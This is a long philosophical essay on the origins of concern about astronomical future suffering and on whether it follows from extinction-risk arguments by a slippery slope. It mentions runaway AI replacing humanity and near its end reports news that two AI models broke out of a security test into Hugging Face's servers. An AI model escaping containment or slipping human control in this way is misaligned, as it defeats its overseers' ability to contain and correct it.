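In *Are increases in existential risks good or bad?* (April 2011), a member writing as Hedonic Treader discussed an essay's estimate that space settlement could produce about 10⁴¹ additional years of life. Hedonic Treader agreed with Bostrom that such a figure outweighs any merely local question, but was troubled by how easily people assumed that all these lives would be worth living. Some 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ of the new beings might be victims of torture. Hedonic Treader thought that increases in existential risk were generally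 good on a negative utilitarian view, while on the classical view the answer depended on the quality of the lives.

The replies contain early versions of several arguments that people still use. Jesper Östman said that fairly happy settlers seemed far more likely than severely tortured ones, and that settlers might rescue suffering creatures on other planets. Carey, who weighed happiness and suffering equally, was unsure whether people now cause more happiness than suffering. He still favored reducing existential risk because he expected people to become more ethical.

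Östman also suggested asking Tomasik, as the person who had probably thought longest about such questions. Tomasik joined a few days later and declined to say whether extinction would be good or bad. He was donating to two animal charities, Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, in the hope that concern for farm animals would eventually grow into concern for the far more numerous wild animals. If humanity survived, its descendants might then reduce suffering in space instead of multiplying it.

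But he also calculated that human survival might well reduce suffering on Earth, because people keep destroying the habitats of wild animals that could otherwise live here for another two billion years. So his anxiety about survival came specifically from what humanity might do in space, which was Bostrom's subject.

### The same stars and the opposite conclusion

In December 2011 Wiblin asked for examples of futures that would contain a great deal of suffering, and Tomasik posted a list. People might spread wildlife to other planets. Scientists might simulate evolution with creatures aware enough to feel the terror of being eaten. Advanced AI might rely on enormous numbers of small programs similar enough to the pain systems in our brains that they would suffer. Tomasik called these programs suffering subroutines and credited the idea to Shulman.

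The list became part of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011), an essay he revised for years. The essay opens with two quotations. In one, the writer Marshall Savage calls it "a crime of unutterable magnitude" to refuse to carry life to the stars. In the other, C. S. Lewis prays that humanity will never get off the Earth and spread its iniquity. Tomasik was closer to Lewis, since he thought settling space would probably cause more suffering than it prevented.

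The argument about scale depends on the energy available from stars, as does Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simulated people in the Virgo Supercluster. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that harvested more of it could run vastly more computations, and unless almost none of them involved suffering, total suffering would probably rise. Tomasik expected this to hold even if every reachable planet were full of miserable animals and our descendants set out to rescue them all.

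He also borrowed the fear of losing control. Many people on the other side of the debate hoped that humans would settle space more kindly than anyone else would. Tomasik tested this hope by supposing that settlement guided by human values would cause half as much suffering as settlement by aliens. On that assumption, humans should go first only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%.

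But human values might not guide the settlement. A runaway AI could replace us, or the kind of competition that Bostrom described could wear away whatever compassion people started with. Suppose that there is an even chance of this, and that the result would be as bad as the aliens. The expected harm from settlement that starts on Earth is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

and *P* must be above 75%. Tomasik thought that hard to maintain, given how little anyone knows about life elsewhere. He also gave reasons why human settlement might be the worse of the two, since people would be more inclined to simulate minds like their own. He treated the numbers as illustrations and remained uncertain whether settlement would be good or bad. In this calculation, a premise that others use to argue for preventing extinction, that people could easily lose control of AI, makes survival look less attractive.

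In December 2012, Tomasik wrote that he too wanted to reduce existential risk in Bostrom's sense, which includes a drastic loss of humanity's potential. He meant to do so by lowering the number of miserable minds in a settled galaxy, and he doubted that making extinction less likely would help.

Shulman wrote a long rebuttal the same week. Tomasik replied that most of its points made no difference to people with a high exchange rate between suffering and happiness. He himself would have wanted thousands of years of happy life in return for one minute of burning at the stake, a ratio of more than a billion to one by duration alone. He accepted that Shulman had made the future look better to people with lower rates, but he still thought that shaping the future might do more good than preventing human extinction.

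That exchange makes it fairly easy to separate Tomasik's forecasts from his moral weights. The forecasts came partly from Shulman and Bostrom, and Shulman could share some of them and still favour survival. Tomasik's firm preference for shaping the future came mainly from his moral weights.

The reversal is clearest in Tomasik's June 2013 essay *Omelas and Space Colonization*. It pairs Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, in which a blissfully happy person from the future begs readers to help bring that future about, with Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on one child's suffering in a locked room. When Tomasik first read the story in 2006, he thought people who objected to Omelas were failing to appreciate how much joy it contained. By 2013 he thought Omelas much better than almost any future we can realistically expect, because its ratio of suffering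 to happiness is so low. He concluded that anyone who would walk away from the city should think twice about settling the galaxy.

By then he no longer believed that happiness had any value in itself, though by 2022 he again thought it had a tiny amount.

### An institute and a name

On 11 July 2013 Tomasik opened a Facebook poll to choose a name for an organisation that would study future suffering. He says on his biographical page, *Brian Tomasik*, that he helped start the Foundational Research Institute that year. In October he left his job at Microsoft to do research. The institute later became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

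The institute's mission statement combined the two histories. In *Our Mission*, Gloor wrote that the institute's main ethical concern was reducing involuntary suffering, though it also valued happiness and people's life goals. His model for how things could go wrong was the treatment of animals. People have kinder attitudes towards animals today than when crowds watched them being tortured for fun, but farming technology means we harm vastly more of them. He feared that spaceships and superhuman AI would have a similar effect.

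His reasons for concentrating on AI could have come from any organisation that worked on existential risk. A superintelligent AI could invent further technologies, including ones for settling space rapidly, and would be very good at protecting its own goals. Influencing those goals now might therefore affect the world for thousands or even millions of years. This reasoning about where a small group can have a lasting effect applies whatever effect the group wants.

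Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) listed mindcrime, the mistreatment of simulated minds, as one way an AI project could fail disastrously. Tomasik had described sentient simulations more than two years earlier, though that does not show that Bostrom got the idea from him. Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong had also been discussing how an AI could avoid accidentally creating people inside its own predictions.

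The term "s-risk" is modeled on "x-risk", short for existential risk. The Timelines page lists Daniel's 2017 talk as introducing suffering risks, but notes that Althaus and Gloor's 2016 essay seems to mention them already. Althaus himself has said that the essay introduced the term. The essay, which is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, starts by criticizing Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and advises people whose priority is suffering to work on suffering risks before extinction risks.

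| Year | Writer | Outcome considered | What the writer made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Smart | Ordinary life, judged only by its suffering | A reason to reject the judgement |
| 2002 | Bostrom | Being alive is worse than not existing | An assumption to set aside |
| 2011 | Hedonic Treader | Space settlement with at least 10³⁰ torture victims | A question that needs thorough study |
| 2011 | Tomasik | Space settlement that multiplies suffering | A reason to improve the future before securing it |
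| 2013 | Bostrom | "Hellish" disasters, much worse than death | A level of severity left unexplored |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Mindcrime | One way for an AI project to fail |
| 2016 | Althaus and Gloor | Suffering risks | A separate category and a priority |

Existential-risk researchers recognised from the beginning that there could be terrible outcomes other than extinction, but for more than a decade they mostly treated them as a side issue. People who already gave priority to suffering made these outcomes a central concern.

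Work on suffering risks has since become harder to tell apart from work on extinction risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its 2026 output a paper on training language models in a way that reduces the effect of hidden bad behaviour and preserves the traits developers want. An organisation that cared only about extinction could have published it.

### Values first, scenarios second

In 2023 Gloor called the motivation for this early research peculiar. He and his colleagues started with a kind of event that would be overwhelmingly bad according to their values, and then studied whether anything like it might happen. They did not begin with evidence that such events were especially likely or easy to prevent. People who want to do good usually start with a problem they can see and ask how to fix it.

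Gloor warned that this order invites two kinds of error. The more familiar is confirmation bias. A researcher who sets out to find ways AI could cause vast suffering will find some, and may not look as hard for reasons why they would fail.

The other is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Suppose that a researcher considers 20 scenarios, each with a true probability of 1%, and that her guess for each is equally likely to be 0.5%, 1% or 2%. At least one guess will almost certainly be 2%. If she then devotes herself to the scenario that looks most likely, her estimate of its probability will be twice the true figure, even if she never wanted any particular answer.

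Suffering risks were also hard to study in practice. They would come about in a world that AI had already transformed, so researchers had to predict what would happen after an event that nobody could yet predict. Gloor thought there was extremely little evidence that anyone could do this. He hoped to get around the problem by influencing the goals of the first powerful AI systems, since agents tend to keep pursuing their goals even in very different circumstances. But that requires understanding how such systems work, and most of the people drawn to the subject by moral conviction were not AI experts. He was writing to persuade alignment researchers to take up some of the work.

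A scenario that people found through a biased search may still be true, but the bias is a reason to put more trust in estimates from people with no special commitment to suffering-focused ethics, or in estimates that go against what the estimator might be expected to favour. Christiano's guess that suffering risks are about 100 times less likely than extinction is of the first kind. DiGiovanni's judgement that the worst suffering risks are much less likely than extinction is of the second, since he works for the organisation that made the subject its main concern. Both estimates are lower than the early claims that suffering risks were about as likely as extinction, as Gloor's warning would lead one to expect, although two estimates are far too few to test it.

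The case against extinction can also start from values. Someone who reads *Astronomical Waste* first learns that the loss of the future would be almost unimaginably large, and only then looks for what might cause it. That reader's estimates of the danger from AI are open to the same two errors. Someone who fears extinction mainly because it would kill people alive today has less at stake in finding a particular threat, but can still overestimate whichever one they pick.

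### Shock and familiarity on LessWrong

The 2017 LessWrong discussion of Daniel's talk shows how the idea reached people who had mostly been thinking about extinction. Cousin_it, who claimed that suffering could be a million times worse than extinction, said the text was clearly the most important thing they had read on the site in a long time and described reading it as "quite a shock".

This reaction puzzled a member called komponisto, who had thought such risks were common knowledge on the forum. Komponisto mentioned that there had even been an infamous scandal about one of them, almost certainly Roko's basilisk, a 2010 post suggesting that a future AI might punish people who had known about it and not helped to create it. Komponisto compared the surprise to the way some people talked as if nobody had worried about AI before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book that mainly summarised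 earlier work.

Kaj Sotala, who wrote that year's paper on suffering risks with Gloor, remembered things differently. In his experience, the accepted view on LessWrong was that if AI went wrong, everyone would probably just die. He had seen people argue about the scandal, but never conclude that there was a whole category of risk that deserved its own research.

Wei Dai recalled some discussion in 2012 and occasionally since. Another member pointed to Tomasik's list from 2011 and the founding of the institute in 2013. Someone else mentioned Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), about a war over whether virtual hells should exist.

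The disagreement narrowed when komponisto explained that anyone who thinks about astronomical stakes already knows the outcomes can be extremely bad as well as extremely good. The idea that preventing the bad outcomes might need its own strategy was less familiar, and komponisto accepted that it might rest on assumptions that were not conventional wisdom there. Sotala replied that he had taken this idea to be the main contribution of Daniel's text.

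Presentation seems to have mattered too. Althaus noted that members had shared his and Gloor's essay on the forum in October 2016, and asked cousin_it whether it had failed to explain the idea. Cousin_it had seen similar articles before, but this article was the first to leave them shaken. Another reader thought that earlier pieces had obscured the point with technical vocabulary, and that "s-risk" was a catchy name for anyone who already knew "x-risk". Gloor said that he and Althaus had deliberately written a balanced essay that set out different moral perspectives, which was why it made no very strong claims.

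A hundred or so comments show that someone could come to worry about suffering risks through concern about extinction. Wei Dai asked whether cousin_it had already seen the point in 2012, and cousin_it answered that the earlier thinking had missed how easy pain is to produce. The comments are self-selected, so they cannot be used to tell how most people come to this worry.

### What the origins can show

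An idea's origin does not settle what it depends on. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, but their arguments rested on much the same premises. Chemistry grew out of alchemy but does not depend on any of its beliefs about turning lead into gold. Likewise, concern about suffering risks could have begun with Popper and still depend on the total view, or begun with Bostrom and not depend on it.

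People's later beliefs are better evidence. Tomasik stopped believing that creating happy beings was a moral priority, and within a few years he worried more about the far future than before. In 2013 he believed that happiness had no value in itself and still feared what might happen in space. His concern about suffering risks therefore cannot have required the premise that failing to create happy lives is a great loss. The premises listed earlier lead to the same conclusion, but his case shows that a person can hold the concern without that premise for years.

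He did need one idea from the case against extinction, the prospect of space settlement. Without it, he would have lost the astronomical numbers and perhaps his reason for being wary of human survival, since he thought people might well reduce suffering on Earth. He would still have been concerned about farm and wild animals, the causes his donations supported in 2011.

Cousin_it's comments, by contrast, show no sign of a prior commitment to Popper's asymmetry or to suffering-focused ethics. A claim about how easy pain is to produce changed cousin_it's mind, adding to an existing worry about AI, though the text that made the claim came from an organisation founded by people with such commitments.

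## What the answer means for the slippery-slope comparison

A slippery slope argument opposes a step that may be harmless in itself because of where it could lead. For example, opponents of voluntary euthanasia warn that legalising it will end with doctors killing patients who never asked to die. Calling suffering risk the next stop after extinction risk makes a similar claim about two beliefs. It can mean that accepting the extinction argument commits a person to the suffering argument, or only that people who accept the first tend to drift towards the second. It can also be a reductio, an attempt to discredit the extinction argument by showing that it leads to an absurd conclusion.

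*The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton 2015) traces the idea to Alfred Sidgwick, who in 1910 described an objection he called the thin edge of the wedge. On Sidgwick's account, a first step leaves us "logically bound" to do something absurd, and we are also led on step by step with no reason to stop anywhere in particular. These two claims are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other, since people don't always take the further steps their reasoning commits them to, and they sometimes take steps it doesn't require.

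Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, distinguished two kinds of slippery-slope objection. Some people object to what lies at the bottom of the slope, as when critics of in vitro fertilisation fear it will lead to experiments on developed embryos. Others object to the slope itself, because any place to stop on it would be arbitrary. Williams thought the central question in either case was what people mean when they say there is a "natural progression" from one thing to the next.

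### Whether one argument commits a person to the other

Accepting the starting point commits someone to the end only if whatever justifies the first also justifies the second. Jefferson's *Slippery Slope Arguments* gives John Keown's case against voluntary euthanasia as an example. Keown argues that a doctor who agrees to a patient's request must already have judged that the patient would be better off dead. The same judgement would justify killing a patient who cannot make a request, so nobody can accept voluntary euthanasia on these grounds and reject killing such patients.

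Neither extinction argument is related to the suffering argument in this way, because even someone who accepts the future-value argument needs a further forecast to conclude that suffering should come first.

Some slippery-slope arguments rely on many small steps instead of one shared principle. If removing one grain from a heap of sand never stops it being a heap, it seems that a single grain must be a heap. Jefferson reports wide agreement that moral arguments of this form are invalid, because a blurred boundary does not show that the two ends are alike. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but it doesn't follow that a limit of 90 would.

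The step from concern about extinction to concern about suffering isn't even blurred in this way. Someone who doesn't take it can usually name the premise she rejects, such as that computers can feel or that preventing misery takes priority. Her stopping point is therefore not arbitrary, even if she is wrong about the premise.

### Whether people tend to move on

One decision can lead to another without logically implying it. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, counts as a slippery slope any case in which a decision you like makes it materially more likely that others will bring about one you oppose. His main example is the fear that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. Registration does not imply confiscation, but it would make confiscation easier because the government would know which houses to search. Volokh stresses that slippage can happen even where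 a principled line exists, because other people may not draw it. LaFollette makes the same point in *Living on a Slippery Slope*.

So the causal claim depends on facts about how people behave, and there are some general reasons to expect a drift. *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …*, Volokh's own summary in The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how a total handgun ban looks like a large step when there is no ban, but a moderate one after a ban on small, cheap handguns. Likewise, someone who already thinks that AI might kill everyone may find it less of a leap that AI might cause vast suffering.

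Perceived similarity matters too. Jefferson describes an experiment by Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford in which people judged, from the number of wild animal species in a region, whether it deserved protected status for its natural beauty. Some of those who had said no changed their minds on learning that a region with a similar number had received that status. This is suggestive, but judging a region by its species count is much simpler than making a moral judgement, as Corner and colleagues acknowledged.

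There is little direct evidence on whether worrying about extinction leads people to worry about suffering risks. Cousin_it, the LessWrong reader whom Daniel's talk shocked in 2017, moved from worrying about AI in general to worrying mainly about suffering. But 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on suffering risks, so few of those who worry about extinction have gone on to make suffering their work. The slope therefore doesn't look very slippery, though many people who worry about extinction may never have met the argument.

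Walton would probably not call this a slippery slope. By his definition, someone on a slippery slope loses control at a point she cannot identify in advance. In his example, a father persuades his daughter never to try heroin because no user knows which dose will leave her unable to stop. People don't usually lose control like this when they follow an argument. Cotra, for example, studied the stranger ideas beyond existential risk and kept her position.

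A group can slide further than its members would individually. Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* shows how one majority can approve a policy, and a different majority a second, when hardly anyone wants both. Suppose a movement of 100 people votes on moral premises. Fifty-one accept that the far future matters greatly, and 51 accept that new happy lives add no value, but as few as two may accept both. If the movement adopts both premises, along with the uncontroversial one that misery is bad, it will have to rank the vast mixed future below extinction, even though up to 98 members reject one of the premises. Someone who worries about effective altruism as a movement could therefore fear a slide even if no individual member had been inconsistent.

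Volokh points out that a society may forgo a good policy because people reasonably fear what will follow. Someone who would otherwise support work against extinction might refuse to listen because they expect to hear next that humanity should never settle space. The claim that one belief leads to another is also a warning only if the later belief is shown to be bad. Jefferson notes that some slopes lead to something better, as when the abolition of slavery eventually led to acceptance of interracial marriage.

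### Using the end to discredit the start

A reductio refutes a premise only if the premise logically implies a conclusion and that conclusion is false. Jefferson notes that even when both conditions seem to hold, the argument can run in either direction, since someone who is sure of the premise can accept the conclusion instead.

The suffering argument's conclusion is not absurd on its face, since almost everyone agrees that a trillion miserable lives would be bad, but people do find it absurd that human extinction might be better than survival. Smart fairly used a conclusion like this against negative utilitarianism, which does imply that a ruler should use a weapon that would painlessly kill everyone. The present-people argument has no such implication, so rejecting the ruler's choice is no objection to a doctor who wants to keep eight billion people alive.

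The future-value argument is more vulnerable to a reductio. On the total view, as noted earlier, a future in which 60% of people are miserable is worse than none. Anyone certain that no future could be worse than extinction must therefore give up the total view, and the future-value argument with it. That would be a genuine reductio, but it requires only a sufficiently bad forecast, not suffering-focused ethics or AI. Most people who imagine 60% of humanity in torment may also prefer to accept that such a future would be worse than extinction.

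### A probability example

Two arguments can support each other without forming a sequence, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a woman sorts her premises into three groups. She gives a probability of 0.5 to the premises both arguments need, such as that people today can influence how AI turns out. She gives 0.6 to those only the extinction argument needs and 0.3 to those only the suffering argument needs. She treats the groups as independent, so learning about one doesn't change her probabilities for the others. For simplicity, each conclusion holds only if all its premises do.

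The extinction conclusion then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, and the suffering conclusion has 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15.

If she becomes certain of the extinction conclusion, the shared premises must be true. The suffering conclusion then depends only on its other premises, which have a probability of 0.3, so its probability doubles from 0.15 to 0.30. If she becomes certain that the extinction argument fails, the shared premises may still be true, because another premise may be at fault. The probability that the argument failed even though the shared premises were true was 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20, and the total probability of failure was 0.70. The shared premises now have a probability of 0.20 ÷ 0.70, about 0.29, and the suffering conclusion has a probability of 0.29 × 0.3, about 0.09.

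| How the arguments are related | Suffering conclusion at the start | If the extinction conclusion holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some premises shared | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Suffering a true further step | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fully independent | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In the middle row, the suffering argument depends on every premise of the extinction argument plus its own, so its probability starts at 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09 and falls to zero if the extinction argument fails. In the bottom row, the two arguments share no premises, so evidence about one doesn't change the probability of the other.

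The suffering conclusion also supports the extinction conclusion. If the woman became certain of the suffering conclusion, her probability for the extinction conclusion would double too, from 0.30 to 0.60. Someone who started with suffering could therefore just as fairly call extinction the next step. If suffering were a true further step, that probability would rise to 1, because nobody could reach the suffering conclusion without first accepting the extinction conclusion.

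If she learns that people today cannot influence AI, her probability for both conclusions should drop to zero. But if she learns only that a premise specific to the extinction argument is false, her probability for the suffering conclusion should stay at 0.15.

Her confidence in the suffering conclusion may even rise, because some of the premises are rivals rather than independent. Suppose the 0.6 is her confidence in the total view. She thinks the premises peculiar to the suffering argument are 20% likely if the total view is true and 45% likely if it is false, because people who give up the total view often adopt the procreation asymmetry. Her overall figure for those premises is still 0.3. But if she gives up the total view and changes nothing else, her confidence in the suffering conclusion rises from 0.15 to 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.23. Tomasik's worries about the far future grew in the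 years after he made roughly this change.

### Where four people may stop

Ruth is a doctor who accepts only the present-people argument. She can consistently stop there if she thinks that choices about who will exist never wrong anyone. But she would then have no general moral reason to advise a couple against conceiving a child who would live briefly in constant pain, and few doctors would accept that. If she agrees that there is such a reason, she can't dismiss a trillion miserable minds just because they don't exist yet. She could still stop at the present-people argument on factual grounds, by doubting that machines can suffer. But if people alive today might live to be trapped in the bad future, that argument already applies to them.

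Omar accepts the future-value argument, which adds up all well-being, good and bad, so he has to count miserable lives as losses. He doesn't have to put suffering first, as the example of the vast mixed future showed. But he can't count digital people when he estimates how much humanity stands to lose and then dismiss digital minds when someone says that they may suffer. If he doubts that computers can feel, he has to use Bostrom's smaller estimate, which counts only biological humans, and he can then consistently set digital suffering aside. The image of successive stops fits him best of the four people.

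Lena rejects longtermism because she thinks nobody can foresee the effects of an action centuries from now. She can consistently reject both the future-value argument and any warning about misery in distant galaxies, provided she is equally sceptical about distant happiness and distant suffering. Her reason doesn't apply to the deaths of people alive today. It also doesn't apply to companies that might create distressed programs within 20 years, because that is well within the period she thinks people can plan for.

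Her answer would be much the same if she discounted the future instead. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years away counts for about 0.004% of a life today, but a life 20 years away still counts for 82%. She can therefore worry about large-scale digital suffering without accepting the astronomical-waste argument, which comes earlier on Cotra's railway.

Ines has campaigned for years against battery cages, so she would come to suffering risks through factory farming rather than extinction. If hens matter because they suffer, then so does anything else that suffers, whatever it is made of. This is a commitment of the kind Keown had in mind, and she can avoid it only by finding a relevant difference or by denying that computers can feel. Her concern for hens doesn't imply that it would be good to fill the universe with happy ones, so she can consistently reject the future-value argument. She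 could hardly be indifferent to the deaths of eight billion people, since they can be harmed too.

### The case that suffering is still a further stop

A critic could accept all this and still object to the method rather than the premises. Both conclusions come from abstract reasoning about events that nobody has seen, and both depend on forecasts of superintelligence and, at the largest scales, of space settlement. People who make such forecasts share blind spots, read one another's work, and can all be misled by the search for important problems that Gloor described. If the method turns out to be unreliable, nobody should expect the suffering argument to survive. Daniel relied on the same overlap when he argued that people who fear extinction by AI bear the burden of proof if they dismiss suffering risk.

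The probability example can illustrate this objection. Suppose the shared premises, including the soundness of the method, have a probability of 0.3, the premises specific to extinction are certain, and those specific to suffering have a probability of 0.5. The two conclusions still start at 0.30 and 0.15. But the extinction argument can now fail only if a shared premise fails, and then the probability of the suffering conclusion falls to zero. Suffering therefore behaves like a true further step when all the doubt is about the shared premises.

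Rizzo and Whitman describe slippery slopes in law, ethics and policy as slopes of arguments, in which accepting one argument makes accepting the next more likely but does not entail it. Similarly, someone who has learned to trust long-range forecasts and large multiplications has fewer objections to the suffering argument, even if some remain. This is a sound reason to call the extinction and suffering arguments related, and for someone who distrusts these methods to be sceptical of both.

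If the method is faulty, a critic should reject both the future-value argument against extinction and the argument about suffering risks. To accept the first and reject the second, she needs an objection that applies only to suffering, which returns the discussion to particular premises. The objection about method also has little force against versions of either concern that barely use that method, such as the argument that extinction would be bad for people alive today and the fear that companies will neglect digital minds.

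The critic is still right on one point, that only the suffering argument needs digital minds that can suffer. Someone who thinks this is the least certain forecast has a reason to be less confident in the suffering argument than in the extinction argument, whichever she heard first.

### Answers to the train problem

The traditional advice for slippery slopes is to fix a stopping point and hold to it, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Rizzo and Whitman list this among several ways to cope, along with accepting the good and bad consequences as a package. A cut-off for very small probabilities is one such rule. These rules are most useful for true slopes, like the button that someone can press repeatedly, where every step has the same justification. Extinction and suffering have real differences that we can appeal to, so an arbitrary rule would be a poor substitute for deciding whether to believe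 the premises.

People who get off can also reboard when they hear a better argument, or ride back when they find they have gone further than their beliefs support. Suppose a utilitarian concludes that the best possible future is a universe filled with tiny minds in constant bliss, then notices that this prospect doesn't appeal to her. She may decide that her theory described her values well in ordinary cases but badly in this one. Riding back would mean giving up the total view and the astronomical-waste argument, but not her concern about misery, because she doubted only that more bliss is always better.

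Chappell, in *The train to crazy town*, rejects the assumption that a person has to choose a single destination. He wants to avoid being either an easy dupe, who accepts every conclusion whose argument he can't refute, or a dogmatist, who trusts convention. People often fail to find the flaw in a plausible argument, and convention has tolerated slavery and factory farming. In 2015, Scott Alexander faced an argument that animals should either count for nothing or outweigh everything else, and decided to drop that whole line of reasoning for the sake of his sanity. Chappell thinks this was a pretty good response and wants to give it a more principled basis.

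Chappell proposes worldview diversification. A person imagines a set of agents, each acting for one moral outlook, and divides her money or time among them roughly in proportion to how credible she finds each outlook. An outlook with enormous stakes then doesn't get everything, and if an outlook turns out to be mistaken, only its share is wasted. He argues that giving strange causes nothing is the unusual position, because it requires great confidence that they are wrong. He accepts that the division is partly arbitrary. He leaves out the size of the stakes because he isn't sure how to include it without letting one outlook dominate the rest again.

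The proposal makes it important to know whether concern about suffering risks is a further step down the same slope. Suppose a donor gives $5,000 to help people now, $3,000 to protect the long-term future and $2,000 to reduce suffering risks. Then she stops believing that it is good to create happy lives. If her reasons for reducing suffering risks depend entirely on her reasons for protecting the long-term future, she should give less to both. If they also rest on a separate concern for suffering, she can keep giving the $2,000 or give more.

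Replying to a reader, Chappell suggested three "buckets" for a donor's budget: pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in the world's capacity, and long shots that could have a high impact. He would add another only for a deeper difference in principle. Work on suffering risks fits two of these buckets, because it aims to reduce suffering and is also a long shot. A donor who loses faith in long-range forecasts should reduce her spending on extinction and suffering risks together, since the case for each depends on those forecasts.

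Some readers doubted that diversification needs a special principle. One argued that each extra dollar does less good as a cause receives more money, so someone trying to do the most good will spread large sums anyway. Another answered that almost all donors in effective altruism give too little for this to matter. If so, Chappell's principle makes a difference to them. He still allows individuals to devote themselves to one neglected cause, since this may be the best way to balance what everyone else is doing. The few dozen people who work on suffering risks could defend their choice on those grounds without claiming that everyone should join them.

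Chappell also suggests that people should never act on speculation that narrows humanity's options, such as arguments for gambling the world's existence on double or nothing or for violence for the greater good. He is open to speculation that protects against a wider range of disasters. By this test, studying how digital minds might suffer is acceptable and trying to hasten extinction is not. The test depends on the kind of action, so the same actions would pass for someone who cared only about total happiness.

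### Strangeness and logical order

Much of the appeal of the train image comes from the feeling that each stop is odder than the last. That feeling changes over time, but the logical relations between the arguments do not. In 2015, many people considered extinction by AI itself to be crazy town. That year, the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

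By July 2026 a writer for the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, was explaining Bostrom's paperclip story to its readers. Zhong Yan (2026) wrote *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article about who should take the blame if AI escapes control, in response to news that two OpenAI models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong reported the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines, but also wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction.

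In November the journal itself went further, publishing Qing Yuan's (2026) essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, and might even threaten human survival. The warning comes directly after passages on faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing bases it on the claim that such dangers cross borders and no country can manage them alone.

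An official journal can be wrong, so its warning is weak evidence that the danger is real. It is better evidence about the railway comparison, because Qing arrived at a threat to human survival through cybersecurity and arms control, without appealing to trillions of unborn people or the astronomical-waste argument. The essay doesn't mention suffering risk, and most of its readers would probably still find the idea bizarre. If digital minds became a familiar subject, their reaction might change within a few years, as it did for extinction, even though the premises would be the same.
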